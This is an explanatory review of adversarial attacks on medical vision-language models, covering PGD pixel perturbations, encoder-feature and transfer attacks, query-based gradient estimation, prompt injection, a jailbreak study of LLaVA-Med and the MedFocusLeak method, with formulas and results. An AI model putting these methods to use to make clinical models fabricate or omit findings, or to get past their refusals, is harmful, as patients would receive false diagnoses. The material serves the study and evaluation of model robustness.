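# Adversarial perturbations that make medical vision-language models report false findings

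## What an image-reading assistant does and what an adversarial perturbation is

A medical vision-language model (VLM) takes a clinical image and text, such as a question or instruction, and answers in text. Developers build these models to draft radiology reports and to answer questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans, microscope slides of tissue and photographs of skin. Like other neural networks that process images, they are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are very small, carefully computed changes to an image's pixels that change the model's output. These changes can sometimes make the model describe a disease the patient does not have or leave out one the patient does have.

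### From pixels to a report

MedGemma, an open medical VLM, is a convenient example because Google Research and Google DeepMind describe how it was built in the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). The software resizes each image to 896 × 896 pixels and rescales every brightness value to between −1 and 1. CT records a much wider range of densities than an ordinary picture can hold, so the software applies three contrast settings to each CT slice (one for bone and lung, one for soft tissue, one for brain) and stores the results as the red, green and blue channels of a single image.

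Next, the vision encoder turns the roughly 2.4 million pixel values into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise what the image contains. The encoder is a neural network, with about 400 million parameters in MedGemma. It learns the features from images paired with text, and nobody assigns them meanings by hand. Google tuned MedGemma's encoder on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, all but about 635,000 of which used small tiles from pathology slides.

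The language model then receives the features along with the user's prompt. It computes a probability for every entry in a vocabulary of 262,000 words and word pieces, the software picks one, and the calculation starts again with that word added to the text. Each step computes

p(next word | image features, prompt, all the words so far).

The last term matters because one early word can change the rest of the paragraph. Suppose the model has written "There is" and "no" is slightly more probable than "a" as the next word. If a change in the features makes "a" more probable, the model may well write "a nodule" instead. It will then give the nodule a size and a location, and perhaps recommend a CT scan, because such sentences usually follow in the reports it learned from.

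Attack studies test medical VLMs on three tasks. In report writing, the model gets an image and produces free text. In question answering, it gets an image and a question ("Is there a pleural effusion?", meaning fluid around the lung), and the answer may be a single word. In image-label matching, the user supplies candidate descriptions, say "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and the model picks the one whose features lie closest to the image's. The survey *Vision Language Models in Medicine* (2025) describes one such model, BioViL, which has an image encoder and a separate text encoder for radiology language. Researchers call these matching models VLMs too, but they don't write text, so a result on one need not carry over to a system that drafts reports.

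### Products and research models in late 2026

Companies in South Korea can already sell software that drafts chest X-ray reports. By 8 April 2026, the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety had approved its first generative AI device, AIRead-CXR from the start-up Soombit.ai (The Biotech Review, *Beyond the Headline*). A second company, Deepnoid, won approval in June for a similar product, M4CXR (Kim, 2026, *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*). Deepnoid launched it in July and claims that it covers at least 41 kinds of abnormality and produces a draft in 2.3 seconds (Herald Business, *딥노이드 “생성형 의료AI 상용화 시작”*).

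Approval does not mean routine use, though. By mid-2026 the ministry had approved 549 AI medical devices of all kinds, and national health insurance covered 49 of them, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's medical AI advances, but clinical adoption remains slow* (2026). When Deepnoid launched M4CXR in July, the company still described getting it into hospitals as a plan.

In the United States, two prominent report drafters had not reached the market. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had granted "breakthrough" designation to First Read, which drafts text for chest X-rays. That status speeds up review but does not permit sale. Aidoc's figure of nearly 2,000 hospitals refers to its wider platform, not to First Read. Harrison.ai received the same designation for its own drafting software, which it said was for investigational use only (*Harrison.ai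 Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). In September, the FDA cleared a chest X-ray product from DeepHealth that detects suspected abnormalities and marks where they are, but does not write reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026).

The companies intend for a radiologist to check and edit every draft, and the main attraction is speed. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* describes a reader study in which five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays and saved an average of 14 seconds per image when they had AIRead's draft.

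Most of the models that researchers attack are not products. MedGemma is meant as a base for other developers to build on. LLaVA-Med, which holds conversations about biomedical images, is a research model, as are BiomedCLIP and PubMedCLIP, which adapt CLIP, a widely used general model for matching images to text. Attacks on these models show what can go wrong with this type of system, but they don't establish how a particular hospital product would behave under the same attack. That depends partly on how much of the product an attacker can access.

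### The perturbation and its budget

Write x for the original image, as a long list of pixel values, and δ for the list of changes. The attacker submits x′ = x + δ, and researchers usually impose the rule

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any pixel may change. Ordinary images store brightness as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so papers write the budget as a fraction of 255. With ε = 8/255, a pixel of brightness 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a shift of at most about 3% of the full range. Budgets from different studies can be compared directly only if they use the same scale. After MedGemma's rescaling to the range from −1 to 1, for example, the same budget becomes 16/255, or about 0.063.

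The rule limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels can change, so an attacker may alter every pixel in the image. Most of the attack's power comes from this freedom. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) repeat the usual explanation that large parts of a neural network behave almost linearly. In a linear system, the effects of separate changes add up. If the attacker chooses the direction of each tiny change so that they all push the output the same way, hundreds of thousands of negligible effects add up to a large one. Random noise of the same size changes the output much less because the effects of its pixel changes mostly cancel.

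Attackers use an optimisation procedure to find which direction to change each pixel. They want the model to make one of two clinical errors, either reporting an abnormality that the image does not contain (a fabricated finding) or failing to report one that it does contain (an omitted finding).

The two errors harm patients in different ways. If a draft describes a lung nodule that does not exist and the doctor accepts it, the patient may have a CT scan and then a needle biopsy of healthy lung. Finlayson and colleagues point out that American doctors often use a positive chest X-ray to justify biopsies, further scans and surgery, so someone could also profit from a false positive. An omitted nodule prompts no follow-up scan, so a cancer that surgeons might have removed early can keep growing.

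### What the attacker has access to

In a full-access attack, also called a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and can use them to calculate how each pixel influences the output. Anyone can download the weights of an open model like MedGemma.

Vendors of commercial products generally keep their weights private, which leaves an attacker two options. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model they possess, then submits the altered image to the target, where it may cause the same error. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target many slightly different versions of an image and keeps the changes that move the output toward the answer they want. A query attack needs no weights, but it does need a system that will accept a great many images from one sender without anyone noticing.

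Some attackers compute a universal perturbation, a single noise pattern that works when added to many different images, so they don't have to compute a new one for each patient. Others use prompt injection instead of noise, which means inserting an instruction or a statement into the model's input, for instance as words written on the image.

### Why an attack success rate needs a baseline

Studies usually summarize an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attacked images for which the model gives the wrong output the attacker wanted. This number means very little on its own, because medical VLMs also make many mistakes on unaltered images.

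Suppose a researcher runs 100 chest X-rays without nodules through a model, which reports a nodule on 20 of them. Its error rate on clean images is therefore 20%. The researcher then perturbs all 100 images, and the model reports a nodule on 30. It had already reported a nodule on 18 of those before the attack, so 12 of the errors are new. The researcher could correctly report a success rate of 30% (30 of 100 attacked images), a success rate of 15% (12 of the 80 images the model originally got right), or a rise of 10 percentage points in the error rate. A second model that reported a nodule on only one clean image and on 30 after the attack would also have a 30% success rate by the first measure, but the attack would have caused nearly all of its errors.

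Measured error rates on clean images run from well below the invented 20% to more than twice that, depending on the model and on what counts as an error. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared reports that five VLMs wrote on unaltered chest X-rays from 478 emergency patients in Seoul who had also had a CT scan the same day. Three chest radiologists graded the reports without knowing who or what wrote them. They found an unacceptable, clinically significant miss in 5.3% of gradings for AIRead, the best performer, and 43.0% for Lingshu, the worst. The rate for reports by the hospital's own radiologists was 13.9%.

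The fabricated findings are just as clear when the reports are checked against CT. AIRead's reports mentioned a lung opacity (a hazy or solid white patch) in 65 of the 221 patients whose CT showed none, and MedGemma's mentioned a pleural effusion in 69 of 276 patients without one. Some omission rates were even higher. Lingshu's reports left out the opacity in 215 of 257 patients who had one, though that count is inflated because CT detects findings that no reader could see on an X-ray.

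The ranking deserves some caution because two of the study's authors are affiliated with AIRead's maker, and a doctors' strike gave the radiologists extra work for part of the period. These concerns matter less for the point about baselines, because even the best model made frequent errors on clean images. Lim and colleagues used "hallucination" for content that no single frontal X-ray could support, such as a comparison with an earlier scan, so the paper's hallucination rates do not count fabricated findings.

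Some attack studies report a model's error rate both with and without the attack. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used written instructions instead of noise. One commercial model, Reka Core, omitted the cancer in 92% of its answers under attack and 41% without an attack, so they gave the success rate as the difference, 51%.

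### From one label to free text

Medical work on adversarial perturbations began with classifiers, simpler programs that output one label and a confidence score. Finlayson and colleagues (2018) built three, for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lung in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin images. On clean images these were right 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6% of the time. With full access to the classifiers and a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255, if pixel values run from 0 to 1), the attack reduced the accuracy of all three to 0%. When the team computed the noise on a separately trained model and transferred it, accuracy was 0.01% on the retinal photographs, 15.1% on the X-rays and 37.9% on the skin images. The separate model had the same architecture as the target, which makes transfer easier than it would be against an unknown product. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) brought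 the argument to a wider public in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, a policy article in *Science*. Their main illustration was a benign mole that a classifier labelled benign with more than 99% confidence and, after the noise was added, malignant with 100% confidence. They also wrote that nobody had yet found such an attack in health care, and that noise of this kind has almost no chance of arising by accident.

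The same kind of perturbation can be used against VLMs with little change. In *Light-weight Fine-tuning Method for Defending Adversarial Noise*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2024) used a public CLIP encoder to compute perturbations for radiology images, under the same kind of limit on the size of the change. They give an example in which LLaVA-Med then wrote a wrong caption.

A classifier with two labels can give only one wrong answer for an image, but a VLM can produce any sentence. An attacker can therefore aim for a particular false statement, such as a mass in a named lobe, and leave the rest of the report accurate. The output also depends on the user's wording, so a perturbation that works with one question may fail with another.

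Free text is also harder to grade than a classifier's answer, because a report can be right about the heart and wrong about the left lung, and somebody has to read it to find out. Automatic scores that compare a report with a reference text save that labour, but they are also affected by style. Google's team used an earlier training version of MedGemma for its report-writing test because at least one such score is sensitive to reporting style, and the later version followed the style of the reference reports less closely. A drop in a text score after an attack may therefore reflect a false finding or only a change in wording.

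A report also reaches the doctor without the confidence figure that a classifier attaches to its label, and clear writing can't replace that figure. In Lim and colleagues' study, graders rated 88.0% of Lingshu's reports as clear, a higher share than for the radiologists' reports, but Lingshu had the most unacceptable misses of any model tested.

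## Attacks with full access to the model: the method and the results

### Projected gradient descent

An attacker with a model's weights can choose a false sentence and compute changes to an image's pixels that make the model write it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which researchers developed for image classifiers and needs only a small change to work on models that write text.

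Suppose an X-ray shows healthy lungs and the attacker wants the report to include "There is a nodule in the right upper lobe." The attacker splits this target sentence into its words, t₁ to tₙ, and runs the model on the image to see what probability it gives each word when the earlier ones are already in place. Those probabilities go into a loss, a single number that is high when the sentence is unlikely:

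L(x′) = −log p(t₁ | x′, prompt) − log p(t₂ | x′, prompt, t₁) − … − log p(tₙ | x′, prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

A word with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a word with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. On a normal X-ray, most of the loss therefore comes from the one or two words that assert the finding, since grammar and common phrasing make the rest of the sentence fairly likely once those words are there.

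The attacker then computes the gradient of the loss, which records, for every pixel value, whether raising it slightly would make the sentence more or less likely. Training uses the same calculation to adjust a model's weights. In an attack the weights stay fixed and the pixels move:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Clip_ε( x⁽ᵏ⁾ − α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) )

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps and α is the size of one step. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel moves by the same amount. Clip_ε then limits each pixel's total change to the perturbation budget. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel of brightness 120 might go to 122, 124, 126 and 128, then stay at 128 even if later steps push it upwards. If the gradient changes sign, the pixel moves back. The attacker repeats the cycle until the model writes the sentence or progress stops.

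A low loss does not guarantee that the model will write the target sentence. The attacker calculates the loss by feeding in the target words as if the model had already written them, but in use the model chooses each word itself. If it still picks "no" after "There is", the high probability of the words that follow "a" in the target has no effect.

An attacker who doesn't care which error the model makes can use the same procedure with a loss that measures how unlikely the correct answer is, increasing it at each step. This untargeted version suits classifiers, where any wrong label counts as a success. To add a fabricated finding to a report, the attacker nearly always needs a target, because pushing the model away from a correct report might only produce an awkward paraphrase of it. The attacker can also use a target to make the model omit a finding, such as "The lungs are clear."

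### Attacks on the vision encoder alone

Some attacks leave the language model out of the calculation. The attacker takes the vision encoder E, picks a second image x_t that does show a nodule, and looks for a perturbation that makes the features of the healthy X-ray resemble those of the diseased one:

make ‖E(x + δ) − E(x_t)‖² as small as possible, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The attacker follows the same steps as in PGD but uses a different loss, which makes the image's features resemble those of another patient's image. The language model then bases its text on those features. In a cruder version, the attacker pushes the features as far as possible from the original ones, without a target.

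These attacks need less access because many VLMs build on encoders anyone can download, such as the CLIP encoder Han and colleagues used against LLaVA-Med. When a model encodes the image without using the prompt, the perturbed features are also the same whatever the user asks.

Attacking the features gives the attacker less control over the draft. If the second patient also had a pacemaker and an enlarged heart, the draft may mention those as well, and an attacker who only pushes features away from their original values can't predict the sentence at all. An attacker can also move an image's features towards text instead of another image. *Medusa* (2025) uses medically plausible but false text, so that a system that looks up related documents before answering retrieves the wrong ones. It computes the noise on a set of substitute models, without the attacked model's weights.

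### A worked example with a linear model

A linear model shows why such a small budget can be enough. Suppose a program decides whether to write "there is a nodule" by multiplying each pixel value by its own fixed weight and adding up the results. The total is a log-odds, so 0 means a probability of 50% and a negative total means less. The image has 224 × 224 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Each weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. On the unaltered X-ray, the log-odds are −0.6, a probability of 35%.

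With a budget of ε = 2/255, the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by 2/255 and lowers every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. A single change shifts the log-odds by less than a hundred-thousandth. All of them push the same way, though, so together they give

150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18.

The log-odds go from −0.6 to +0.58, and the probability of "there is a nodule" goes from 35% to 64%.

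Now suppose each value moves by the same 2/255 but a coin toss decides whether it goes up or down. About half of the changes push towards "nodule" and half push away. What remains after they cancel typically has a size of

√150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.003,

which leaves the probability at 35%. The computed perturbation is about 388 times as effective as random noise of the same strength, and 388 is just the square root of the number of values. The advantage therefore grows with image size. For MedGemma's input of 896 × 896 × 3 values the same argument gives a ratio of about 1,550.

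The effect depends on the starting log-odds as much as on the shift. Had the clean log-odds been −4 (a probability of about 2%), the same perturbation would have raised them to −2.82 (under 6%), and the model would almost certainly still have written nothing about a nodule. Small perturbations are most dangerous on images where the model was already undecided. The effect also depends on how the software picks words. If it always takes the more probable option, the shift from 35% to 64% changes the sentence every time, but if it draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities, the false sentence becomes a little less than twice as common.

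### Where a real VLM differs

In the linear model, a single step finds the best perturbation because the gradient is the same for every image. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the pixel values change, so PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, measured the effect of the extra steps. They further trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier already trained on photographs, on three yes-or-no tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma. They then attacked each classifier with full access and a budget of 1/255, comparing a single full-size step with PGD.

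| Images | Accuracy, no attack | One large step | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 91.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Skin images | 87.6% | 30.0% | 0.4% |

On retinal photographs and X-rays, one step was nearly as effective as PGD, so the linear approximation is fairly accurate there. On the skin images, the single step left 30% of answers correct and PGD left almost none. When there are only two labels, an accuracy of 0% means that the classifier found a collapsed lung in every healthy chest and missed it in every affected one.

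The linear example also assumes that the attacker's exact numbers reach the model. In practice, software stores the image in a file, may compress it, and resizes it before the encoder reads it. Ma and colleagues found that the chest X-ray classifiers failed on more than 98% of images even at a budget of 0.3/255, less than a third of one brightness level. Rounding removes a change that small when the image is saved with 256 levels. Attacking the network's input directly therefore shows how fragile the network is, but an attacker who has to deliver an image file faces a somewhat harder problem. Pixels that are already fully black or fully white can also change in only one direction, and X-rays have many of them.

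A VLM's later words also depend on its earlier ones. Suppose the chance that a report opens by asserting a nodule rises from 35% to 64%, as in the linear example. If the model recommends a CT scan in 60% of reports that open this way and 1% of those that don't (both invented figures), the chance of a CT recommendation rises from about 22% to 39%, even though the perturbation doesn't directly affect the later words.

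The same dependence can work against the attacker. The model uses the image features again for every word, so if the perturbation affects only the opening, later sentences may still reflect the healthy lungs. The report might describe a nodule and then call the lungs clear, which a careful reader would notice. An attacker who includes the whole passage in the target has to control more words with the same perturbation budget.

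### Whether medical images are easier to attack than photographs

Ma and colleagues are the usual source for the claim that medical images are especially easy to attack. They found that PGD and two similar methods cut their classifiers' accuracy below 1% with perturbations of about 1/255. They write that attacks on photographs often need more than 8/255 to succeed reliably.

They offer two explanations, the complex texture of medical images and a network too large for the task. For several example images, they mapped which pixels most affect the output, and in some of the medical ones the sensitive area was much larger than in the photographs. They think texture is only part of the answer, since many photographs have complex textures too. They put more weight on the size of the network. ResNet-50 was designed to sort photographs into many categories, and deciding whether a retina is diseased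 is a simpler task. They argue that when a network has far more capacity than it needs, its output can change abruptly around each image. Their plots support this, since the loss climbs steeply around medical images and stays fairly flat around photographs.

The comparison of budgets is much weaker than the explanations suggest. The 8/255 figure comes from an earlier paper by other researchers and describes targeted attacks, in which the model has to produce one particular wrong label. Ma and colleagues ran untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts, on classifiers with two labels. In their own data, untargeted attacks worked better when there were more labels. At 0.3/255, a single large step left accuracy at 16.3% on X-rays with two labels, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four. If this trend continues, untargeted attacks should also be easy on photographs with hundreds of labels,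 which a figure for targeted attacks doesn't show.

The medical classifiers were also less capable than their accuracy suggests. The chest X-ray classifier was right on 94.0% of clean images, but its AUC was only 61%. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one, and guessing would give 50%. A gap that wide usually means that one label dominates the test set, so a classifier can be right most of the time by nearly always giving the common answer. The classifiers may have been fragile partly because they had learned very little about the disease. A smaller uncertainty is the scale of the perturbation budget. The team rescaled images to the range −1 to 1, and if they measured the budget on that scale, 1/255 is only half a brightness level. The classifiers would then look even more fragile compared with photograph classifiers,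 provided the earlier paper used the ordinary scale.

Other groups confirmed that medical classifiers are vulnerable but did not settle whether they are more vulnerable than other classifiers. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked three published models, for melanoma, diabetic eye disease and 14 chest conditions, and found all three unreliable. The chest model is the closest to a model that writes reports because it can name several conditions at once. Besides accuracy, the study recorded a "fooling ratio", the percentage of images on which the model's answer changes after the perturbation. Unlike accuracy alone, this ratio leaves out errors the model would have made anyway.

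The claim that models are more vulnerable on medical images than on photographs remains unproven for VLMs. Ma and colleagues tested only classifiers, and their main explanation, spare network capacity, doesn't transfer easily. A VLM's encoder may have learned from tens of millions of image-text pairs, and writing a report is a far richer task than choosing between two labels, so it isn't clear that the network has capacity to spare. Image texture might still matter. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) suggests another possible reason for X-rays, that a diagnosis often depends on a faint mark in one small area while the network also picks up signals with no clinical meaning. But it says only that such models "may be particularly sensitive". It also cites reviews that found substantial vulnerability in report-writing systems, but that finding doesn't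 show that they are more vulnerable than systems that work on photographs.

A fair comparison would attack one VLM on both scans and photographs, with the same attack budget, kind of question and type of target. It would also subtract the clean-image error rate from each result, because a general VLM is likely to be worse at reading scans even without an attack.

### Perturbations that survive a change of question

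PGD as described so far computes the perturbation for one prompt, and the effect may vanish if the doctor words the question differently. Someone who tampers with an image before it reaches the doctor usually won't know what the doctor will ask.

In *SPARTA*, Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the attack's dependence on the wording of the prompt in medical question answering. Their method optimises an image perturbation to make the model answer wrongly, while optimising adjustable text in the prompt to counteract the perturbation. A perturbation that still works against this text is less likely to depend on one particular wording. Each perturbation is made for a single image and works across questions, whereas a universal perturbation works across images.

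The attack also computes the perturbation in the frequency domain. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from slow ones that carry broad shading to fast ones that carry edges and grain. The attack adjusts the strength of these patterns, which changes the pixels.

The average attack success rate across three medical VLMs and four sets of medical questions was 67%, compared with 62% for the baseline method. The gain of five percentage points is modest. The 62% may be more important, because it means an existing method already carried over to new questions most of the time. These averages can also hide wide differences between models and question sets.

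Some of these successes may not be false findings. Question sets for medical VLMs typically mix clinical questions with simpler ones about which organ or type of scan the image shows. A model that calls a kidney a liver has made a serious error, but it hasn't invented a disease. On yes-or-no questions about disease, a single success rate also combines fabricated findings with omitted ones, and it may count answers that were wrong before the attack. The result is good evidence that a doctor's choice of words offers limited protection, but much weaker evidence of how often an attack of this kind would make a model report a particular false disease to a doctor.

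The protection may be even weaker for products that draft reports automatically, because they may use the same prompt for every patient. An attacker who learns that prompt does not need a perturbation that works across questions.

### False and missing nodules in chest CT reports

Irshad, Kim and Kim (2026), in *No Evidence of Disease*, developed a targeted attack designed to change the content of reports that models write from three-dimensional chest CT scans. Their threat model, Clinically Risky Adversarial Report Generation, defines which alterations to a chest CT report are both clinically realistic and dangerous. They sought alterations to high-risk findings such as nodules and other lesions.

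This definition is stricter than the ones most attack studies use. If a perturbation turned the report into nonsense, the report would score very poorly on any automatic comparison with the reference text, but no radiologist would act on it. A report that reads normally but gets one finding wrong could harm a patient, and the error might barely lower the score.

The team attacked two CT report models, which they describe as state of the art, using scans from RadGenome, a public set of chest CTs. They report that the attack made the models both omit high-risk findings and fabricate them. To their knowledge, nobody had previously shown this for current CT report models. A CT scan also has far more values for an attacker to change than an X-ray, about 79 million for 300 slices at 512 × 512 pixels. By the square-root argument of the linear example, aligned changes to that many values could have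 nearly 9,000 times the effect of random ones. Models usually shrink the scan first, which reduces this ratio.

Models that write CT reports make so many errors on unaltered images that any attack's success rate should be read against that baseline. *RadMatch* (2026) audited 13 models on unaltered images from four CT datasets. None recovered more than 38% of the clinically significant findings, and outside one of the datasets none recovered more than 25%. The models also added between 0.4 and 3.2 unsupported significant claims per report. On chest CT, only two models made fewer significant errors than a template report, and only on one dataset (1.67 and 1.91 errors per report, against 2.11 for the template).

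A model that finds 38% of nodules omits 62 in every 100 on unaltered scans, so if it omitted 95 after an attack, the attack would account for only about 33. The 38% covers all significant findings, though, and a model could be better or worse at nodules in particular. For fabrication, the useful count is the number of scans on which the model reports a nodule only after the attack, in the place the attacker chose.

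Irshad and colleagues also alter the text prompt that the models receive with the scan. Their main result is for both changes together, so it doesn't establish what an altered scan would do with the original prompt. The vendor or the hospital sets the prompt, so someone who tampers with a scan on its way to the hospital's software has no obvious way to rewrite it. An attacker who can rewrite the prompt may not need to alter the scan. To separate the two effects, researchers could run the model four times on each case: with nothing changed, with only the scan changed, with only the prompt changed, and with both changed. If the prompt alone produces most of the false nodules, the attack is closer to prompt injection than to an adversarial perturbation of an image.

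### What a jailbreak study adds

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made part of this comparison on a VLM in *Medical MLLM Is Vulnerable*, but for a different kind of attack. They tried to jailbreak LLaVA-Med, which means getting it to answer requests it should refuse, such as how to speed up a disease without the patient noticing. They had full access to the model and compared three methods. The first applied PGD to the image. The second left the image unchanged and optimised a short string of text at the end of the question. The third worked on both and, at each step, kept whichever change lowered the loss more.

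On harmful questions, the image attack succeeded 72.7% of the time, the text attack 80.6% and the combined attack 81.6%, one percentage point more than text alone. Huang and colleagues conclude that the text side of these models is weaker. The image attack ran for only ten steps, which may understate its strength, although ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by 20/255, two and a half times a budget of 8/255. Models also learn to refuse mostly through text, so text may matter more for breaking refusals than for changing what a model reports from a scan. Still, the figures show that nearly all of a joint attack's success can come from the text.

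They count an answer as a success if it contains none of a fixed list of refusal phrases, even if it is medical nonsense, which is very different from reporting a false finding. By this measure, four other medical VLMs answered the plain harmful questions between 67.7% and 90.5% of the time without any attack, using unaltered images.

Huang and colleagues treat false abnormalities as a possible side effect, warning that a jailbroken medical model may produce unverified diagnoses and treatment recommendations. Requests to detect abnormalities were among those LLaVA-Med complied with most readily, and a model that complies with such a request on a normal image may well name a disease that isn't there. The study's scores measure refusals, the similarity of question and answer, and the similarity of question and image. None compares an answer with a diagnosis, so the 81.6% does not estimate how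 often the attack fabricated a finding.

The study's harmless questions are more relevant to false findings. Huang and colleagues paired images with ordinary questions that described the wrong type of scan or the wrong body part. Under attack, LLaVA-Med refused between 0.7% and 2.6% of these questions. Without an attack, the other four models refused between 1.1% and 8.5%. Some of the mismatches are mild, such as calling an MRI scan a CT, so an answer could still describe the image correctly. But when the question names a body part that the image doesn't show, any abnormality the model reports there is fabricated.

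## Attacks on models whose weights are hidden

The weights of commercial models are private, so attackers are limited to transfer attacks and query attacks. Both have worked on medical images. Reported success rates range from 6% to 99%, and much of that variation comes from differences in how teams chose targets and counted successes.

### Why noise computed on one model works on another

In the linear example of the previous section, the attacker moved each of 150,528 pixel values in the direction its weight favoured and shifted the log-odds by 1.18. Now suppose the attacker has only a substitute model, whose weights have the same sign as the target's for a fraction q of the values. Changes to those values push the target the right way and all the others push it the wrong way, so the log-odds move by

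(2q − 1) × 1.18.

If the substitute and target models agree on half the gradient signs, as they would by chance, the attack doesn't shift the target's log-odds. If they agree on 75%, the shift is 0.59, enough to raise the probability of "there is a nodule" from 35% to 50%. Even 51% agreement gives a shift of about 0.024, roughly eight times what random noise achieves. A poor copy of the target can therefore still be useful if the attacker can change enough pixels.

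Separately trained networks tend to respond alike because they learned from similar images and captions, but often the simpler reason is that developers reuse the same vision encoder. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) computed noise on one of the CLIP encoders and tested it on models that caption photographs, using another VLM to judge whether each caption was wrong. One established method succeeded 97.0% of the time on OpenFlamingo, which contains that encoder, and 41.8% of the time on LLaVA, which has a higher-resolution version of it. The rates were 24.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and 24.6% on InternVL3, whose encoders are different.

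An attack that changes the target model's features succeeds only if those changes also alter its text. Zhang and colleagues compared the patches of a photograph that matter most to LLaVA while it writes with those that matter most to a CLIP encoder on its own. They took the top fifth of patches for each and divided the shared area by the combined area, which gave 0.11, the value expected if each fifth were picked at random. Noise aimed at the patches most important to the encoder may therefore miss those the full model relies on.

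Attackers have two standard ways to make the noise more likely to work on the hidden model. They compute it on several substitute models at once, so that it doesn't depend on features peculiar to one, and they randomly crop and resize the image at every step, so that it doesn't depend on exact pixel positions.

### Estimating a gradient from the answers

In a query attack, the attacker doesn't need a substitute but does need the target to reveal how probable it considers each answer. The attacker picks a random pattern u that raises some pixel values slightly and lowers others, submits the image with the pattern added and then with it subtracted, and compares the two losses:

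g ≈ [L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)] / (2σ) × u

Here σ sets the strength of the pattern, and L is the same kind of loss as before, high when the false answer is unlikely. The attacker should move the image in the direction of the pattern if adding it makes the false answer more likely, and in the opposite direction if subtracting it does. One pair of queries gives a very rough estimate, so the attacker averages over many patterns, takes a step as in projected gradient descent, and repeats the process.

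These attacks can need many queries. Testing an image's 150,528 values one at a time would take more than 300,000 queries for a single step. Attackers reduce this number by trying only smooth patterns, an approach known as a low-frequency prior. For example, if they draw patterns on a 28 × 28 grid and enlarge them to full size, they need to estimate only 2,352 values across the three colour channels.

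*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* applied this method to the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma and to the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model. The questions came from MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical exam questions, and the images included radiology, pathology and electrocardiograms. The attack changed more than 40% of the answers the models had originally got right.

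The result still provides fairly little evidence about false findings in reports. On a multiple-choice question, the attacker only has to make a wrong letter more probable than the correct one, and the wrong answer may concern a treatment or the name of an organ. In a report, no single word's probability determines the outcome. The attack also uses the model's scores for the next word, which a hospital product may not show its users. If a product returns only text, the attacker gets much coarser feedback and normally needs more queries.

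The noise was less effective when it could change only brightness. X-rays and CT scans are greyscale, so this weaker version is the realistic one for them. In the linear model, forcing all three colour channels to change together halves the effect if their weights are unrelated. The paper appears on the website of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, but the listing doesn't show whether it was accepted to the main conference or to a workshop, where review is usually less strict.

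### MedFocusLeak

Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues designed MedFocusLeak, a transfer attack specifically for medical images, and presented it in *When Background Matters* at the July 2026 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Older transfer attacks leave visible marks on greyscale scans. The researchers wanted noise that clinicians would be unlikely to notice, so MedFocusLeak puts all of it in the background and leaves the diagnostic part of the image unchanged.

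The attack first uses GPT-4 to make a few small edits to the true findings, such as changing "left" to "right" or "mild" to "moderate". The software prints the false text on a blank white image, then alternately adjusts the image and the wording to produce a target whose features encode the false diagnosis. The segmentation model MedSAM then outlines the part of the scan that matters for the diagnosis, and the software selects the ten largest square patches outside it. It alters those patches over 300 steps of 1/255 each, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, to make random crops of the scan resemble the target in the features of four CLIP encoders.

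A second term in the loss concerns attention, the weight that a model gives to each part of the image as it processes the text:

log(attention on the diagnostic region) − log(attention on the background)

Lowering this number shifts the substitute model's attention from the lesion towards the altered patches. Ghosh and colleagues expected the effect to transfer to other models because they regard attention as common to different architectures.

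They ran the attack on 1,000 images from public collections, covering X-ray, CT, MRI, mammography, ultrasound and close-up skin photographs, and tested the altered images on six target models. For each image, GPT-4 compared the target's answers to the original and altered versions and scored the difference from 0 to 1. The highest scores went to plausible changes in an important diagnostic detail, and scores near 0 went to answers that switched to another type of scan or added unrelated information.

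| Target model | MedFocusLeak | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL 8B (open, general) | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (open, general) | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision (medical) | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| MedVLM-R1 (medical) | 0.40 | 0.35 |

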